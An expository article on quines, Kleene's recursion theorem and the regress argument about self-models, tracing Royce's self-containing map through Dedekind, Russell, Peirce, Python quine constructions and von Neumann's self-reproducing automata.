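# Quines, Kleene's recursion theorem and the regress of the map that contains itself

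## Royce's map and the basic vocabulary of programs

A quine is a computer program that takes no input and prints exactly its own text. The second recursion theorem, proved by the American logician Stephen Kleene, guarantees that every general-purpose programming language has quines, and that a program can compute with its own text as well as print it. Quines and the theorem belong to computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what step-by-step procedures can and cannot do. They also bear on the regress argument, an older argument in philosophy that no finite system can have a complete model of itself, because the model would have to contain a model of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. The best-known illustration of this regress is a map that contains itself.

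### The perfect map of England

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Josiah Royce* describes Royce (1855–1916) as the leading American proponent of absolute idealism, the view that a single all-encompassing consciousness unites everything real in its thought. Royce described the map in 1899, in the long *Supplementary Essay* to volume one of *The World and the Individual*, the published version of his Gifford Lectures at Aberdeen.

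Royce first defined a map A′ of a region A as perfect if every smallest detail of A, whether a point or a particle, has its own corresponding detail in A′, at any scale. He then added the condition that the map of England be drawn on a levelled patch of English ground. The map is then one of the markings on the surface of England, so a perfect map of that surface must contain a picture of itself. That picture must also contain a picture of itself to be exact, and the series has no last member.

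If England is 500 kilometres long and the scale is 1 to 1,000, the map is 500 metres long, the map of the map is half a metre, and the third map is half a millimetre. The fifth is a few atoms across, and the sixth is smaller than an atom. Royce granted that nobody could build this, and that the ground under the map would have to be infinitely divisible. He claimed only that if an observer with perfect eyesight ever came to a last map, with no map inside it, the observer would know that the map-maker had failed to carry out the plan.

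The maps shrink toward a single point, which lies exactly on its own image. Charles Sanders Peirce, a logician whose lectures had influenced Royce, used the same example in his Harvard lectures of 1903. In the passage *Degenerate Thirdness*, Peirce called that point the precise analogue of pure self-consciousness, because it represents itself and nothing else. He added that the idea was neither his nor Royce's, and that he had used it thirty years earlier.

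Royce wrote the essay to answer the British idealist F. H. Bradley, who took endless series as a mark of contradiction. By Bradley's reasoning, a perfect map inside its own territory cannot exist, because it leads to an endless series. Royce took his answer from the German mathematician Richard Dedekind, who had called a system infinite if its elements can be paired one to one with the elements of a proper part, meaning a part that leaves something out. The whole numbers have this property. If 1 is paired with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on, every number has its own partner, yet the partners are only the even numbers. The same rule takes the even numbers to the multiples of 4, and those to the multiples of 8, just as the mapping takes England to the map and the map to the map of the map. No finite collection can do this, since four things, for example, cannot be paired one to one with three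 of themselves.

Royce concluded from the perfect map that a territory containing an exact image of itself must be infinite, not that such a territory was impossible. He denied that "to be self-representative is, as such, to be self-contradictory", and argued that reality as a whole is a system of this kind, complete and actually infinite, with the map as its "type and image". Hardly anyone would accept that view of reality now, and Peters (2008), in *Resemblance made absolutely exact*, doubts that absolute idealism has a single living advocate. But the mathematical half of Royce's argument does not depend on the metaphysics. Bertrand Russell (1919), in *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy*, used the map as a striking example of a collection that matches a part of itself. He set aside the nesting of maps within maps as interesting but irrelevant to his purpose, and turned to the numbers.

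Royce also noticed two ways in which a finite system can represent itself. An inexact map, on which one mark stands for many details, need not show itself. A finite system can also match the *whole* of itself exactly. For example, in a system of four items a, b, c and d, b can stand for a, c for b, d for c and a for d. Royce put both cases aside because they generate no infinity. They matter more for computer programs, which are finite.

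Royce's image also spread beyond metaphysics. Alfred Korzybski, the Polish engineer behind the slogan "the map is not the territory", told the American Mathematical Society in 1931 that an ideal map would contain a map of the map, and so on endlessly. He credited Royce, and repeated the point in *Science and Sanity* (1933). He was comparing maps to language, which people can use to talk about language. In *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* (Mapping as Process), the map scholar Matthew Edney complains that Korzybski took Royce's illustration of infinity and turned it into a supposed property of maps.

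According to Peters, the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges came across Royce's map around 1921 in a book by Russell, almost certainly the *Introduction*. Borges later published a much shortened paraphrase of Royce that looks like a quotation. It appears in the extract *Jorge Luis Borges on fiction and reality*, where Borges also suggests that a map inside a map disturbs us because, if characters in a book can be readers of that book, its readers may be fictitious too. Scholars sometimes confuse Royce's map with the one in Borges's *Of Exactitude in Science*, which is as large as the empire it depicts.

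### Programs, inputs and encodings

Programs are a better test case for the regress argument than Royce's map of England, which nobody can draw. A program is finite, anyone can write out every symbol of it, and there is no dispute about what counts as an exact copy.

A program is a list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgement or guesswork. Its *program text* is the finite string of symbols that specifies it. Here is a small one, Double, in a made-up language close to English:

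```
read n
set t to 0
if n is 0, print t and stop
add 2 to t and take 1 from n
go to line 3
```

The letters n and t name two places in memory, each holding a whole number. The number the first line reads is the *input*, and what the third line prints is the *output*. With the input 3, Double adds 2 to t three times, prints 6 and stops.

Boaz Barak's textbook, *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science* (2019), stresses early that what a program computes is distinct from how it computes it. A *function* assigns an output to each input, which for Double is twice the input. A *program* is one way of getting from input to output. A program that added n to itself in a single step would compute the same function as Double, but its text would be quite different. A function is *computable* if some program, given any input, eventually prints the right output and stops. Most functions on the whole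 numbers have no program, because all program texts can be listed but there are too many functions to list. Some programs don't always stop. If "and take 1 from n" were cut from the fourth line of Double, the program would still handle the input 0 but would run forever on every other input. Logicians therefore also speak of *partial* computable functions, which have no output for some inputs.

A program's text is a string of characters, which can be turned into a number. In the standard code that computers use, r is 114, e is 101, a is 97, d is 100, a space is 32 and n is 110. If we write each code with three digits, the first line of Double becomes 114101097100032110. To get the line back, we cut the number into groups of three digits and look up each group. The whole text of Double has 87 characters, counting line breaks, so it becomes a 261-digit number. This is an *encoding*, a fixed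 rule that turns programs into numbers or strings, with a rule for turning them back.

Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, did this for his computing machines before there were any programming languages. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, is always in one of a finite number of internal configurations. Turing wrote each machine's instructions using a few symbols, then replaced each symbol with a digit. In Teller's summary of the paper, A becomes 1, C becomes 2, and so on up to 7 for the semicolon. The resulting "description number" identifies exactly one machine.

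The choice of code makes almost no difference. Barak's *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science* uses another code, which lists a machine's rules as whole numbers and then writes the list in zeros and ones. Barak also treats any string that does not properly describe a machine as the description of a trivial machine that stops at once, so every string describes some machine.

Double takes a number as input, and its own text is encoded as a number, so Double can run on itself. The output would be another 261-digit number, beginning 228202194, which is twice Double's own number. The run would take far longer than the age of the universe, since Double adds 2 at a time, but the instructions allow it. Double receives a complete description of itself, down to the last symbol, and no endless series appears. However, Double only doubles the description, which someone else had to supply.

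### Interpreters and the universal machine

Double's text does nothing until an *interpreter* carries it out. An interpreter is a machine or program that reads a program text and follows its instructions. An interpreter for the little language above would store Double's text, a marker for the next line to carry out, and the current values of n and t. It would look up the marked line, carry out the instruction, move the marker and repeat until it reached "stop". *Universal Computer Programs* (Kapfhammer, 2025) gives the example of the programming language Python, whose interpreter runs any Python program and whose exec command runs program text stored as a string.

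Whether Double's text is a program or data depends on how it is used. The interpreter outputs 6 when given the text and the number 3, while a program that counts characters outputs 87 when given the same text. Course slides from Princeton University describe data and programs as both being sequences of symbols, interpreted in different ways.

Turing proved that one interpreter is enough. There is a single *universal machine*, U, which takes a program text p and an input x and gives the same output as p would give on x. In symbols, writing p(x) for the output of p on x,

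U(p, x) = p(x).

For example, U(Double, 3) = 6, where Double is the program and 3 is the input. If p runs forever on input x, U(p, x) runs forever too.

U has a fixed, finite set of rules, yet it can run programs much longer and more complicated than itself. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto explain that U receives the other machine's rules and symbols as a string on its tape, so a machine with more of them only takes up more tape. (The theory lets the tape grow as needed, which no real computer can do, although at any moment the machine has used only a finite stretch of it.) U can therefore run its own text as well. If U receives the text of U, together with Double and the number 3, the outer U runs the inner U, which runs Double, and the output is still 6.

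The same holds for any programming language that can express a universal machine, which is what "general-purpose" means in this subject. Python qualifies, and so would the little language of Double with a few more instructions. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis. Stanford University's *Turing Machines Part Three* states it as the claim that no effective method of computation is stronger than a Turing machine. The thesis is an unproven hypothesis about the world, but it has survived every test so far. If it is right, the choice of language will not affect anything important about self-description.

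### Text and state

A program's text stays the same while the program runs, but the values of its variables and the line it will execute next can change. If we stop Double on the input 3 after its seventh step, the next line to execute is the fifth, n is 1 and t is 4. These facts and the text together make up the program's *state*, which is everything that determines what it does next. Someone who had the state could finish the run by hand and print the right answer, but they could not work out the next step from the text alone, because its 87 characters are the same at every step and on every input.

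The two also differ in size. On the input n, Double takes 3n + 3 steps and is in a different state at each one. It takes 12 steps for the input 3 and 3,000,003 for the input 1,000,000, but its text stays the same and would fit in a text message. Royce's map is more like the state. It had to show every marking on the surface of England, whatever had made it, and drawing the map added another.

A "complete description" of a program could thus mean its text or its state, and the fact that seems to count against the regress argument concerns the text. Double had to be given its own number as input. A quine takes no input, prints its own text in full and stops, and that text is a finite string with no endless nest of smaller copies inside it. Yet Dedekind's point that no finite thing matches a proper part of itself detail for detail still holds. Is the argument from the map wrong, or was it about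 something else?

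## The regress argument, premise by premise

The answer depends on what the argument assumes. In full, it has four premises:

1. The map shows every detail of the territory.
2. The map is a proper part of the territory. Each mark on it is one of the territory's details, and at least one detail lies outside it.
3. The map shows different details by different marks.
4. The territory has finitely many details.

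Any three of these premises can be true together, but all four cannot. A "detail" is anything the map has to show, such as a tree or a line of ink, and a "mark" is whatever on the map stands for a detail. The argument doesn't depend on the map being paper or the territory being ground, so for a machine or a mind we can read "system" for "territory" and "self-model" for "map".

### Why the premises conflict

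The conflict is easiest to see by counting. Suppose a field has ten details, and four of them are marks on a map lying in the field. Premises 1 and 3 together require ten different marks, one for each detail, but the map has only four. Even a map with nine marks would be one short, and premise 2 rules out making the tenth detail a mark as well. The same is true for any other whole number of details.

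The count shows that the plan fails, but it doesn't produce Royce's endless series of maps. We can get the series without premise 4 by following a single detail. Suppose an oak stands in the field, outside the map, and the map has a mark for it. That mark is also a detail of the field, so the map has a mark for it too, and then a mark for that mark. The chain can't return to the oak, because everything after the oak is on the map and the oak is not. It can't return to an earlier mark either, because that mark would then stand for two different details, which premise 3 rules out. The chain therefore continues through new marks forever, and the field has infinitely many details. In symbols, if f(x) is the mark for the detail x, and t is the oak, then t, f(t), f(f(t)) and so on are all different.

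The regress does not depend on how long the map takes to draw. Royce saw that readers might think the problem is that the map-maker can never finish, because each new line is one more thing to draw. So in the supplementary essay, *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*, he asks the reader to suppose that a perfect map of England simply exists in England, no matter how or when anyone made it. Infinitely many maps then exist at once. A faster map-maker would not help, because the chain from the oak does not involve time either.

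Premises 1 to 3 describe a territory that can be paired one to one with a proper part of itself, the marks on the map. Such a territory is infinite by Dedekind's definition, which contradicts premise 4.

Royce liked the definition because it is positive. People usually call a series infinite because they fail to find its end, whereas Dedekind needed only a rule for matching a whole with a part. Dedekind proved that infinite collections exist with an example that is closer to self-models than any map is. He took the collection of everything that could be an object of his thought. For each thing s in it, the collection also contains the thought that s can be an object of his thought. Different things give different thoughts of this kind, and some things, such as Dedekind's own ego, are not thoughts of this kind. (Royce put a question mark after the ego when he quoted the proof.) The collection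 therefore matches a proper part of itself and is infinite.

Dedekind's proof is about what someone *could* think of. He had only finitely many actual thoughts by any given day, so most of the thoughts in the proof never occurred to him. Royce made a similar concession when he called the self a self-representative system in its complete expression, but "not in our own psychological life from instant to instant". So Dedekind's proof gives no reason to think that a person contains a complete model of themselves at any moment.

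### Russell's reflexive classes

In *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy*, Russell called a class, or collection, *reflexive* if it matches a proper part of itself in this way. The points of Royce's England form such a class, so an accurate map has as many points as England, although it covers only part of the country.

One of Russell's number examples shows how little premise 2 requires. It pairs 0 with 1, 1 with 2, 2 with 3 and so on. The "map" is then every whole number except 0, the map of the map is every number from 2 onward, and the next map begins at 3. Each map leaves out only one member of the collection before it, yet the series never ends. A self-model that covered nearly all of a system would lead to the same regress as a small one.

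Leibniz and many others thought that such pairings proved infinite numbers impossible, because a part would equal the whole. Russell replied that "equal" is vague. If it means only that the members pair off, an infinite collection can have a part equal to the whole without contradiction. He thought people find this absurd because they apply rules for finite numbers to all numbers. *Wholes, Parts, and Infinite Collections* (2009) asks whether Russell might have had fewer problems if he had kept the common-sense view that a whole is greater than its part. On that view, premises 1 to 3 would already be contradictory, so the argument would not need premise 4. Mathematicians have overwhelmingly sided with Russell. The dispute does not affect finite systems, since everyone agrees that a proper part of a finite collection has fewer members than the whole.

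Every reflexive class is infinite, but in 1919 Russell knew of no sound proof that every infinite class is reflexive. Such a proof needs some form of the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many arbitrary selections at once. The regress argument doesn't need the axiom, because it relies only on the fact that reflexive classes are infinite.

### A field at 1 to 1,000

Real maps have a smallest mark, so the nesting has to stop. For example, a map of a square field 1 kilometre wide, at a scale of 1 to 1,000, is 1 metre wide. Suppose the map lies in the field with its south-west corner 300 metres east and 600 metres north of the field's south-west corner, and the printer's finest mark is a square 1 millimetre wide.

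The map has room for 1,000 rows of 1,000 marks, and each mark stands for one square metre of ground. The map takes up exactly one of those square metres, so it appears on itself as a single dot, and that dot is the whole map of the map. The nesting stops at this second map because a third would have to be a thousandth of a millimetre wide, which is far too fine for the printer.

Either premise 3 or premise 1 fails here, depending on what "show" means. The marks are 1 millimetre wide and lie in the field, so premise 2 commits us to counting details of that size, and the field has a million million of them. Every detail lies in some square metre that has a mark, so in a loose sense the map still shows them all. But each mark now stands for a million details, which violates premise 3. The dot that stands for the map, for example, stands for all million of the map's marks together, and nobody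 could work out from it what any one of them looks like. Someone might object that a dot shared by a million details doesn't show any of them, in which case premise 1 fails instead, but the map has too few marks on either reading.

A better printer would postpone the end:

| Finest mark | Marks across the map (1 m wide) | Marks across the map of the map (1 mm wide) | Marks across the third map (0.001 mm wide) |
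|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 1,000 | 1 | less than 1 |
| 0.1 mm | 10,000 | 10 | less than 1 |
| 0.001 mm | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

Making the print a thousand times finer adds one more map to the series. It also adds to what the map has to show, because the finer marks are themselves details of the field. At every print size in the table, the field has a million times as many details as the map has marks.

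Suppose instead that the same map has to show only whole square metres, each with a single colour. The field then has a million details, and the map has a separate mark for each, so the map is complete. It even includes itself, as one dot of the right colour. Premises 1, 3 and 4 hold, but premise 2 is false, because a mark 1 millimetre wide is too small to be one of the details. Whether the map is complete or a million times too small therefore depends on whether its own marks are among the details it has to show.

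Ordinary pictures that contain themselves also leave out detail. Oxford University Press (2014) gives the example of the artwork on old Quaker Oats packaging, which depicts itself. The smallest copy is a smudge, but the picture still counts as depicting itself. A finite picture can easily do this as long as it doesn't have to reproduce all of its own detail.

### The point that lies on itself

The shrinking maps close in on one point, which Peirce took as a picture of self-consciousness. In the field, its position is easy to calculate. A place x metres east of the field's western edge appears on the map x/1,000 metres from the map's western edge, which is itself 300 metres into the field. Its image therefore lies

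300 + x/1,000

metres east. Start at the western edge, where x is 0. Its image is at 300 metres, the image of that place is at 300.3, the next is at 300.3003, and the next at 300.3003003. Starting from the eastern edge gives 301, then 300.301, then 300.300301. Both series settle on 300.300300..., and that place is its own image. The same calculation for the other direction gives 600.600600... metres north.

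There can't be a second such point. The map puts the images of any two places a thousand times closer together than the places are. If two points both lay on their own images, the distance between them would have to equal a thousandth of itself, and only zero does. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Contraction-mapping principle* lists the general result among the fundamental statements of the theory of distance. The argument is the one in *Proof of the fixed point theorem*, which shows that repeated images get closer together and converge on a fixed point, and that any two fixed points must coincide. The result also holds if the map lies at an angle. In the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Fixing a Fixed Point*, a user can repeatedly shift, turn and shrink a rectangle and watch the copies converge on their common point. The Axiom Academy gives the example of a city map lying flat on a table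 in that city, where exactly one printed dot is directly over the place it marks.

Peirce's conditions in *Degenerate Thirdness* are not quite strong enough to guarantee a single point. He let the map distort the provinces "to any extent", provided that it matched points one to one and kept boundaries in order. For example, a map of a round field with a radius of 100 metres could show the inner 80 metres at full size, exactly where they are, and squeeze the outer ring from a width of 20 metres to 10. This matches the whole field one to one with part of itself, and the nested maps have radii of 90 metres, 85, 82.5 and so on. They close in on a disc 160 metres across, and every point of the disc lies on its own image. To be sure of just one point, we need the map to shrink all distances by at least some fixed proportion, as any map with a constant scale does.

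Peirce's other condition, that the country have a single boundary line, does matter, because it excludes a ring-shaped country. A map-maker there could narrow the ring and give it a quarter turn, and no point would lie on its own image. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proved some years later that any map of a country without holes, drawn within that country, has at least one fixed point, however much it bends and stretches, provided it doesn't tear.

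Peirce held that representation normally involves an object, a sign of the object, and something that takes the sign as a sign. In the nested maps, each map represents the country to the next map in the series. At the common point all three are the same, which is why Peirce compared it to pure self-consciousness. He described pure self-consciousness as a mere feeling with "a dark instinct of being a germ of thought", and granted that this sounded nonsensical.

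He also asked why such a point counts as a representation at all. He answered that it is an incomplete one, a single point on a continuous map that as a whole represents the country. *Glimpses of Unsurveyable Maps* (Wagner, 2011) quotes Peirce's review of Royce's book, published in *The Nation*, where Peirce applies the same picture to ideas. If an idea represents a whole life as the map represents England, the point where the maps meet is the idea's consciousness of itself. Peirce reasoned that an idea is a state of mind with a conscious purpose and so "must evidently be self-conscious".

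The geometry proves that the point exists on the map, but it gives no evidence that a mind contains such a point. In the review, Peirce assumes that ideas are conscious of themselves. The comparison is still useful because it separates representing oneself from representing oneself completely. Someone could know everything about the point at 300.3003 metres and still know nothing about the oak or anything else in the field. Even a point that represents only itself requires an infinitely fine map. On the map with 1-millimetre marks, the point falls inside the dot that stands for the whole map, and that dot represents a square metre of ground.

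### The premises open to a defender

Royce avoided the contradiction by giving up premise 4 and accepting an infinite territory. A defender of *finite* self-models must keep premise 4 and so must reject one of the other three.

Rejecting premise 1 means accepting that the model leaves things out. Wagner gives a reason to think this is no great loss. Political, climate, road and underground maps each omit some things, and people judge each map by what they need it for. A defender could likewise hold that a self-model is complete if it includes everything relevant to some purpose. But it is difficult to say which details are relevant without simply picking the ones the model happens to include.

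A defender who rejects premise 3 lets one mark stand for several details. This destroyed information on the printed map of the field, but it does not always do so. If a farmer has ploughed a field into 500 identical furrows, a map-maker can draw one furrow and write "500 of these" beside it, and a reader can then redraw every furrow exactly. The shortcut works only because the furrows are identical. The reader also has to know what the note means, and that knowledge is not on the map.

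Premise 2 can be attacked in two ways. One is to deny that the model is smaller than the system. In Lewis Carroll's novel *Sylvie and Bruno Concluded* (1893), Mein Herr describes a map on the scale of a mile to the mile. Farmers object that it would shut out the sunlight, so the people "use the country itself, as its own map", and find that it does nearly as well. Every detail then stands for itself, so nothing is missing and the map contains no smaller map. Royce's system of four items, in which each item stands for another, is exact in the same way, because it maps the whole system onto itself.

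Wagner objects that maps as large as Carroll's are no longer maps, since a map is meant to give instructions that people can follow. He compares the country that serves as its own map to a scheme in Swift's *Gulliver's Travels*, whose inventors propose to abolish words and instead carry around the things they want to talk about. Someone who holds up a red square can't make clear that they mean its colour rather than its shape. A country used as its own map has the same defect, because it doesn't single anything out.

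The other way to reject premise 2 is to deny that the system must contain the model. The premise assumes that the map is already drawn and takes up ground that it must also show. A system might instead contain only the means of drawing the map and draw it somewhere else, just as a program's printout is not part of the program's text.

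## Quines: programs that print their own text

A printout lies outside the program that produces it, but the program still has to get every character right, and the obvious method fails. Programs usually print a text by holding it between quotation marks. Suppose a language uses the marks « and », so that one quotation can sit inside another:

```
print «hello»
```

This program has 13 characters and prints only 5. To print all 13, we can quote them:

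```
print «print «hello»»
```

The new program prints the old one, but it is 21 characters long itself. Quoting it in turn gives a 29-character program that prints those 21 characters. The word "print", the space and the two quotation marks make any program of this form eight characters longer than the text it prints, so it could print its own text only if it were infinitely long.

As *Programs as Diagrams* (2022) points out, a quine can't contain its whole text as a quotation. Like the map in the field, the quotation is only part of what it has to reproduce, so it is always too short. The quine has to contain something shorter than its full text and expand it when it prints.

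### One string, printed twice

The eight missing characters are the same every time, so the program's instructions can add them. The program can therefore have two parts. Part A stores the text of part B in quotation marks, under a name. Part B first prints the stored text with the name and quotation marks added, which gives part A. It then prints the stored text alone, which gives part B.

Here is a quine of this kind in Python:

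```
b = 'print("b =", repr(b)); print(b)'
print("b =", repr(b)); print(b)
```

The first line is part A. It gives the name b to the 31 characters between the single quotation marks, and those characters are exactly the second line, which is part B. Python's repr command puts a text in quotation marks, the way a programmer would type it. If we count the line break at the end of each line, the program has 70 characters, and this is how it prints them:

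| Characters | What appears | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | `b =` | the short quotation in part B |
| 4 | a space | print leaves a space between two items |
| 5 | `'` | repr |
| 6–36 | `print("b =", repr(b)); print(b)` | the stored string |
| 37 | `'` | repr |
| 38 | a line break | the end of the first print command |
| 39–69 | `print("b =", repr(b)); print(b)` | the stored string again |
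| 70 | a line break | the end of the second print command |

All 70 characters of the output match the program. The same 31 characters appear in it twice, first as data and then as instructions, and only the quotation marks distinguish the two. One stored string supplies both copies, much as the drawing of one furrow represented all 500 in the farmer's field. This avoids an endless series because the string contains its own name, b, rather than a copy of itself, and Python looks up what b stands for when the program runs.

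The repr command also lets Part B print the single quotation marks it needs without containing any. A single quotation mark inside the stored string would end the string early. In languages without such a command, programmers often refer to the mark by its code number, 39.

University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem* gives a shorter Python quine, with 41 characters:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
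print(s % s)
```

Here the string is a template for the whole program, with a gap at `%r`. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template. It also prints `%%` as a single percent sign, while `\n` stands for the line break. As before, the template is shorter than the program, and the program uses it twice.

### What self-printing costs

Part B can do more than print the program's text. If we add `; print(6*7)` to the end of the second line and to the end of the stored string, the program prints its own text and then 42. The addition has 12 characters and appears twice, so the program grows from 70 characters to 94.

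In general, a one-line program of n characters becomes a self-printing program of 2n + 74 characters. For a program of a million characters, that is 2,000,074. Line breaks and some other characters add one more each, because Python writes them with a backslash inside quotation marks. Making a long program self-printing therefore roughly doubles its length, and no program needs another level of quotation, however long it is.

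*A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (Jones, 2013) describes the same doubling in a self-reproducing program that stores its instructions as a tree. The program contains its working instructions and a quoted copy of them, but the computer can store the shared pieces once and refer to them from both places. The program may therefore take much less space in memory than on paper.

The doubling isn't unavoidable. Part A could store a compressed version of part B, and part B could print the compressed version in quotation marks and then the expanded version without them. If the text shrinks to a quarter of its length, the total is about 1.25n plus a constant. Running the stored text with Python's exec command makes the second copy unnecessary:

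```
exec(s:='print("exec(s:=%r)"%s)')
```

This 33-character quine stores its instructions once, as the string s, then runs the string and prints it. A one-line program of n characters now grows to only n + 35 characters when it is made self-printing. With compression as well, the self-printing version of a long program could even be shorter than the original.

Some languages make the task trivial. Jones discusses one in which an asterisk stands for the text of the program currently running. The interpreter already has that text, so a program can print it without containing any quotation. Programmers who write quines for fun consider it cheating for a program to read its own file in this way. For the regress argument, such a program is like Double, which needed someone else to supply its number. The 70-character quine, by contrast, produces its text using only its own instructions and a string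 shorter than itself.

### Von Neumann's blueprint

People also raised the regress argument against self-copying machines. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), which includes a study of a factory that would copy itself on the Moon, reports it as a common objection to the idea that a machine could copy itself from its own description.

The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann (1966), in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, ran into this difficulty as a shortage of space. His machine lives on an endless grid of square cells, each of which is always in one of 29 states. It builds another machine by putting the cells of an empty area into the right states, and it reads those states from a plan, which is itself a row of cells. For a machine in a rectangle of α by β cells, the plan has to list αβ states and six other numbers, with a punctuation mark after each.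 It therefore takes up at least

2αβ + 12

cells. A machine of 100 by 100 cells has 10,000 cells, and its plan needs at least 20,012. The machine can't have its own plan inside its rectangle, for the same reason that a map with four marks can't show ten details.

Von Neumann's solution was to give the machine a separate plan that describes the machine but not the plan itself. The machine has three components: a builder that constructs whatever a plan describes, a copier that duplicates any plan, and a controller that switches them on in turn. The builder follows the plan and produces a second builder, copier and controller, which do not yet have a plan. The copier then duplicates the plan and attaches the copy to the new machine, completing it.

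Copying is the decisive step, because a copier of fixed size can copy a plan of any length. It doesn't need a description of the plan, just as a photocopier doesn't need a description of the page. In an earlier version, from lectures in 1949, the machine had to make two copies of the plan before building, because the builder used up the plan as it worked. Both versions use the plan once as instructions and once as an object to copy.

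Von Neumann said that "the process is not circular", even though the plan describes a machine that has to read the plan. He had specified the builder, copier and controller to work with any plan, and only then chose the plan that describes them.

Von Neumann also considered a machine that would copy itself by inspecting itself, without a plan. NASA reports a regress objection to this idea too, that the part doing the inspecting can't inspect itself, and suggests that several inspecting parts could share the work. Von Neumann had a more practical worry. To find out what state a cell is in, the machine has to send it a signal and observe the reaction, and in a working machine the signal may set off changes elsewhere, whereas a plan stays still while the machine reads it. He also thought that direct copying would probably lead to logical paradoxes, but he did not prove this.

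Von Neumann left the manuscript unfinished when he died, and the logician Arthur Burks completed the design. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969) also describes the earlier version, in which the machine floats on a lake among an unlimited supply of spare parts. Its plan is a zigzag chain of girders. A joint with an extra girder sticking out stands for 1, and a joint without one stands for 0.

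The Python quine is organised in the same way. The stored string is the plan, the command `print(b)` turns it into working instructions, and `repr(b)` copies it as a plan. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar piece-by-piece comparison for a one-line relative of the Waterloo quine. The comparison is limited because a quine prints a text that something else has to run, whereas von Neumann's machine builds a second working machine. *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* treats self-printing programs and self-copying machines as fundamentally different.

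Quines and von Neumann's self-reproducing machine respond to changes in a similar way. Von Neumann noted that a random change to the builder, copier or controller usually leaves a machine that can't fully reproduce. But if the plan also describes some extra device, a change to that part of the plan passes to every later generation. We can see something similar by adding a comment, `# hi`, which Python ignores, to the 70-character quine. If we add it only to the second line, the printout leaves it out. If we add it only to the stored string, it appears in both the string and the second line of the printout, and of every printout after that.

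### The machines that worked out their missing part

In 1963 C. Y. Lee and James Thatcher described Turing machines that print their own descriptions. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, explain that such a machine can start without a description in its memory. A hard-wired part of the machine writes a description of everything except itself into memory. That part is so simple that the rest of the machine can compute its structure from what it wrote, which completes the description. Freitas and Merkle conclude that the supposed infinite regress is baseless.

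The hard-wired part corresponds to part A of the Python quine, and the inference corresponds to the command `print("b =", repr(b))`. But the word "infer" may overstate what happens. If we type an extra space before the equals sign in the first line of the quine, the program still runs but prints that line with only one space, because part B never reads the text of part A. It prints the standard line for storing the string b, which is correct only if part A was written in the standard way. Similarly, many different circuits could write the same partial description. The machine arrives at the right one because its designer built the hard-wired part by the rule that the rest of the machine applies in reverse.

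These machines were large. Margenstern and Rogozhin (1998) report in *Some small self-describing Turing machines* that Thatcher's had 2,532 instructions. They reduced the number to between 206 and 275, depending on the encoding.

Self-printing programs for real computers appeared at about the same time. Hamish Dewar, a lecturer at the University of Edinburgh, wrote the first known example in the 1960s, in a language called Atlas Autocode. The name came later, from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Hofstadter named the programs after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who had constructed a sentence from the phrase "yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation".

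Quine's sentence consists of that phrase written twice, first in quotation marks as the subject and then without them as the predicate. It means that it is itself false, though it doesn't use the words "this sentence". It is a paradox because it is true if and only if it is false. A quine has the same structure but contains no claim, so it leads to no paradox.

### Why quines look alike

The construction works without quotation marks. In *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs*, Moss carries it out in a language with only two symbols, 1 and #. The instruction `1#` writes a 1 in the machine's first memory place, and `1##` writes a #, so a program has to print a text one symbol at a time.

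Moss builds a program called diag, which takes any text x and produces the instructions for writing x, followed by x itself. If x is `1#`, for example, diag produces `1#1##` followed by `1#`. Moss then runs diag on the text of diag. The result is a new program, self, which consists of the instructions for writing diag, followed by diag. When self runs, its first part puts the text of diag into memory. Its second part is diag, which finds that text there and produces the instructions for writing diag, followed by diag. That is the text of self. In symbols,

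self = diag(diag).

The program diag has 176 symbols, and the instructions for writing it have 426, so self has 602. Self is about 3.4 times as long as diag because this language needs two or three symbols to write each symbol. The doubling in Python therefore depends on being able to quote text with few extra symbols. Moss also puts diag into English, as the command to "write the instructions to write what you see before it".

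*Programs as Diagrams* constructs a quine in a similar way, by taking a suitable program with two inputs and fixing the program's own text as the first input. This method works in any general-purpose language. Entries in quine competitions mostly exploit the peculiarities of particular languages, so they can look very different from one another. But they all have to overcome the problem that kept `print «hello»` from being a quine. A quotation is shorter than the program that contains it, so at least some of the output has to come from something other than copying each quoted character once.

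A few quines avoid the problem by having almost nothing to print. In some languages an empty file is a valid program that prints nothing, and one such program won a prize for the worst abuse of the rules in a contest for obscure programs. In others, the program `1` displays 1. Most programmers don't count these as true quines, since neither program constructs its text.

The two-part method also extends to groups of programs. Moss asks in one exercise for two different programs that each print the other, and in another for an infinite series in which each program prints the next. Programmers have built a loop that passes through 128 languages before returning to the first program. All of these rely on running a program on its own text, a step much older than the programs themselves. As Jones points out, Kleene's 1938 proof in essence builds a self-reproducing program, although there was not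 yet a computer to run it.

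## Kleene's recursion theorem: programs that use their own description

Printing is only one of the things a program can do with its own text. It could also measure the text, search it for a word or compare it with another program's text, and Kleene's theorem covers every such task at once. Let Q be any partial computable function with two inputs, x and y, where x is a program text and y is ordinary data. Then there is a program e such that, for every y,

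e(y) = Q(e, y).

On the left, e is a program running on the input y, and on the right it is a text that Q works on. The equals sign means that both sides give the same output or both run forever. So we can describe a task that needs the text of the program doing it, and some program will do that task with only y as input.

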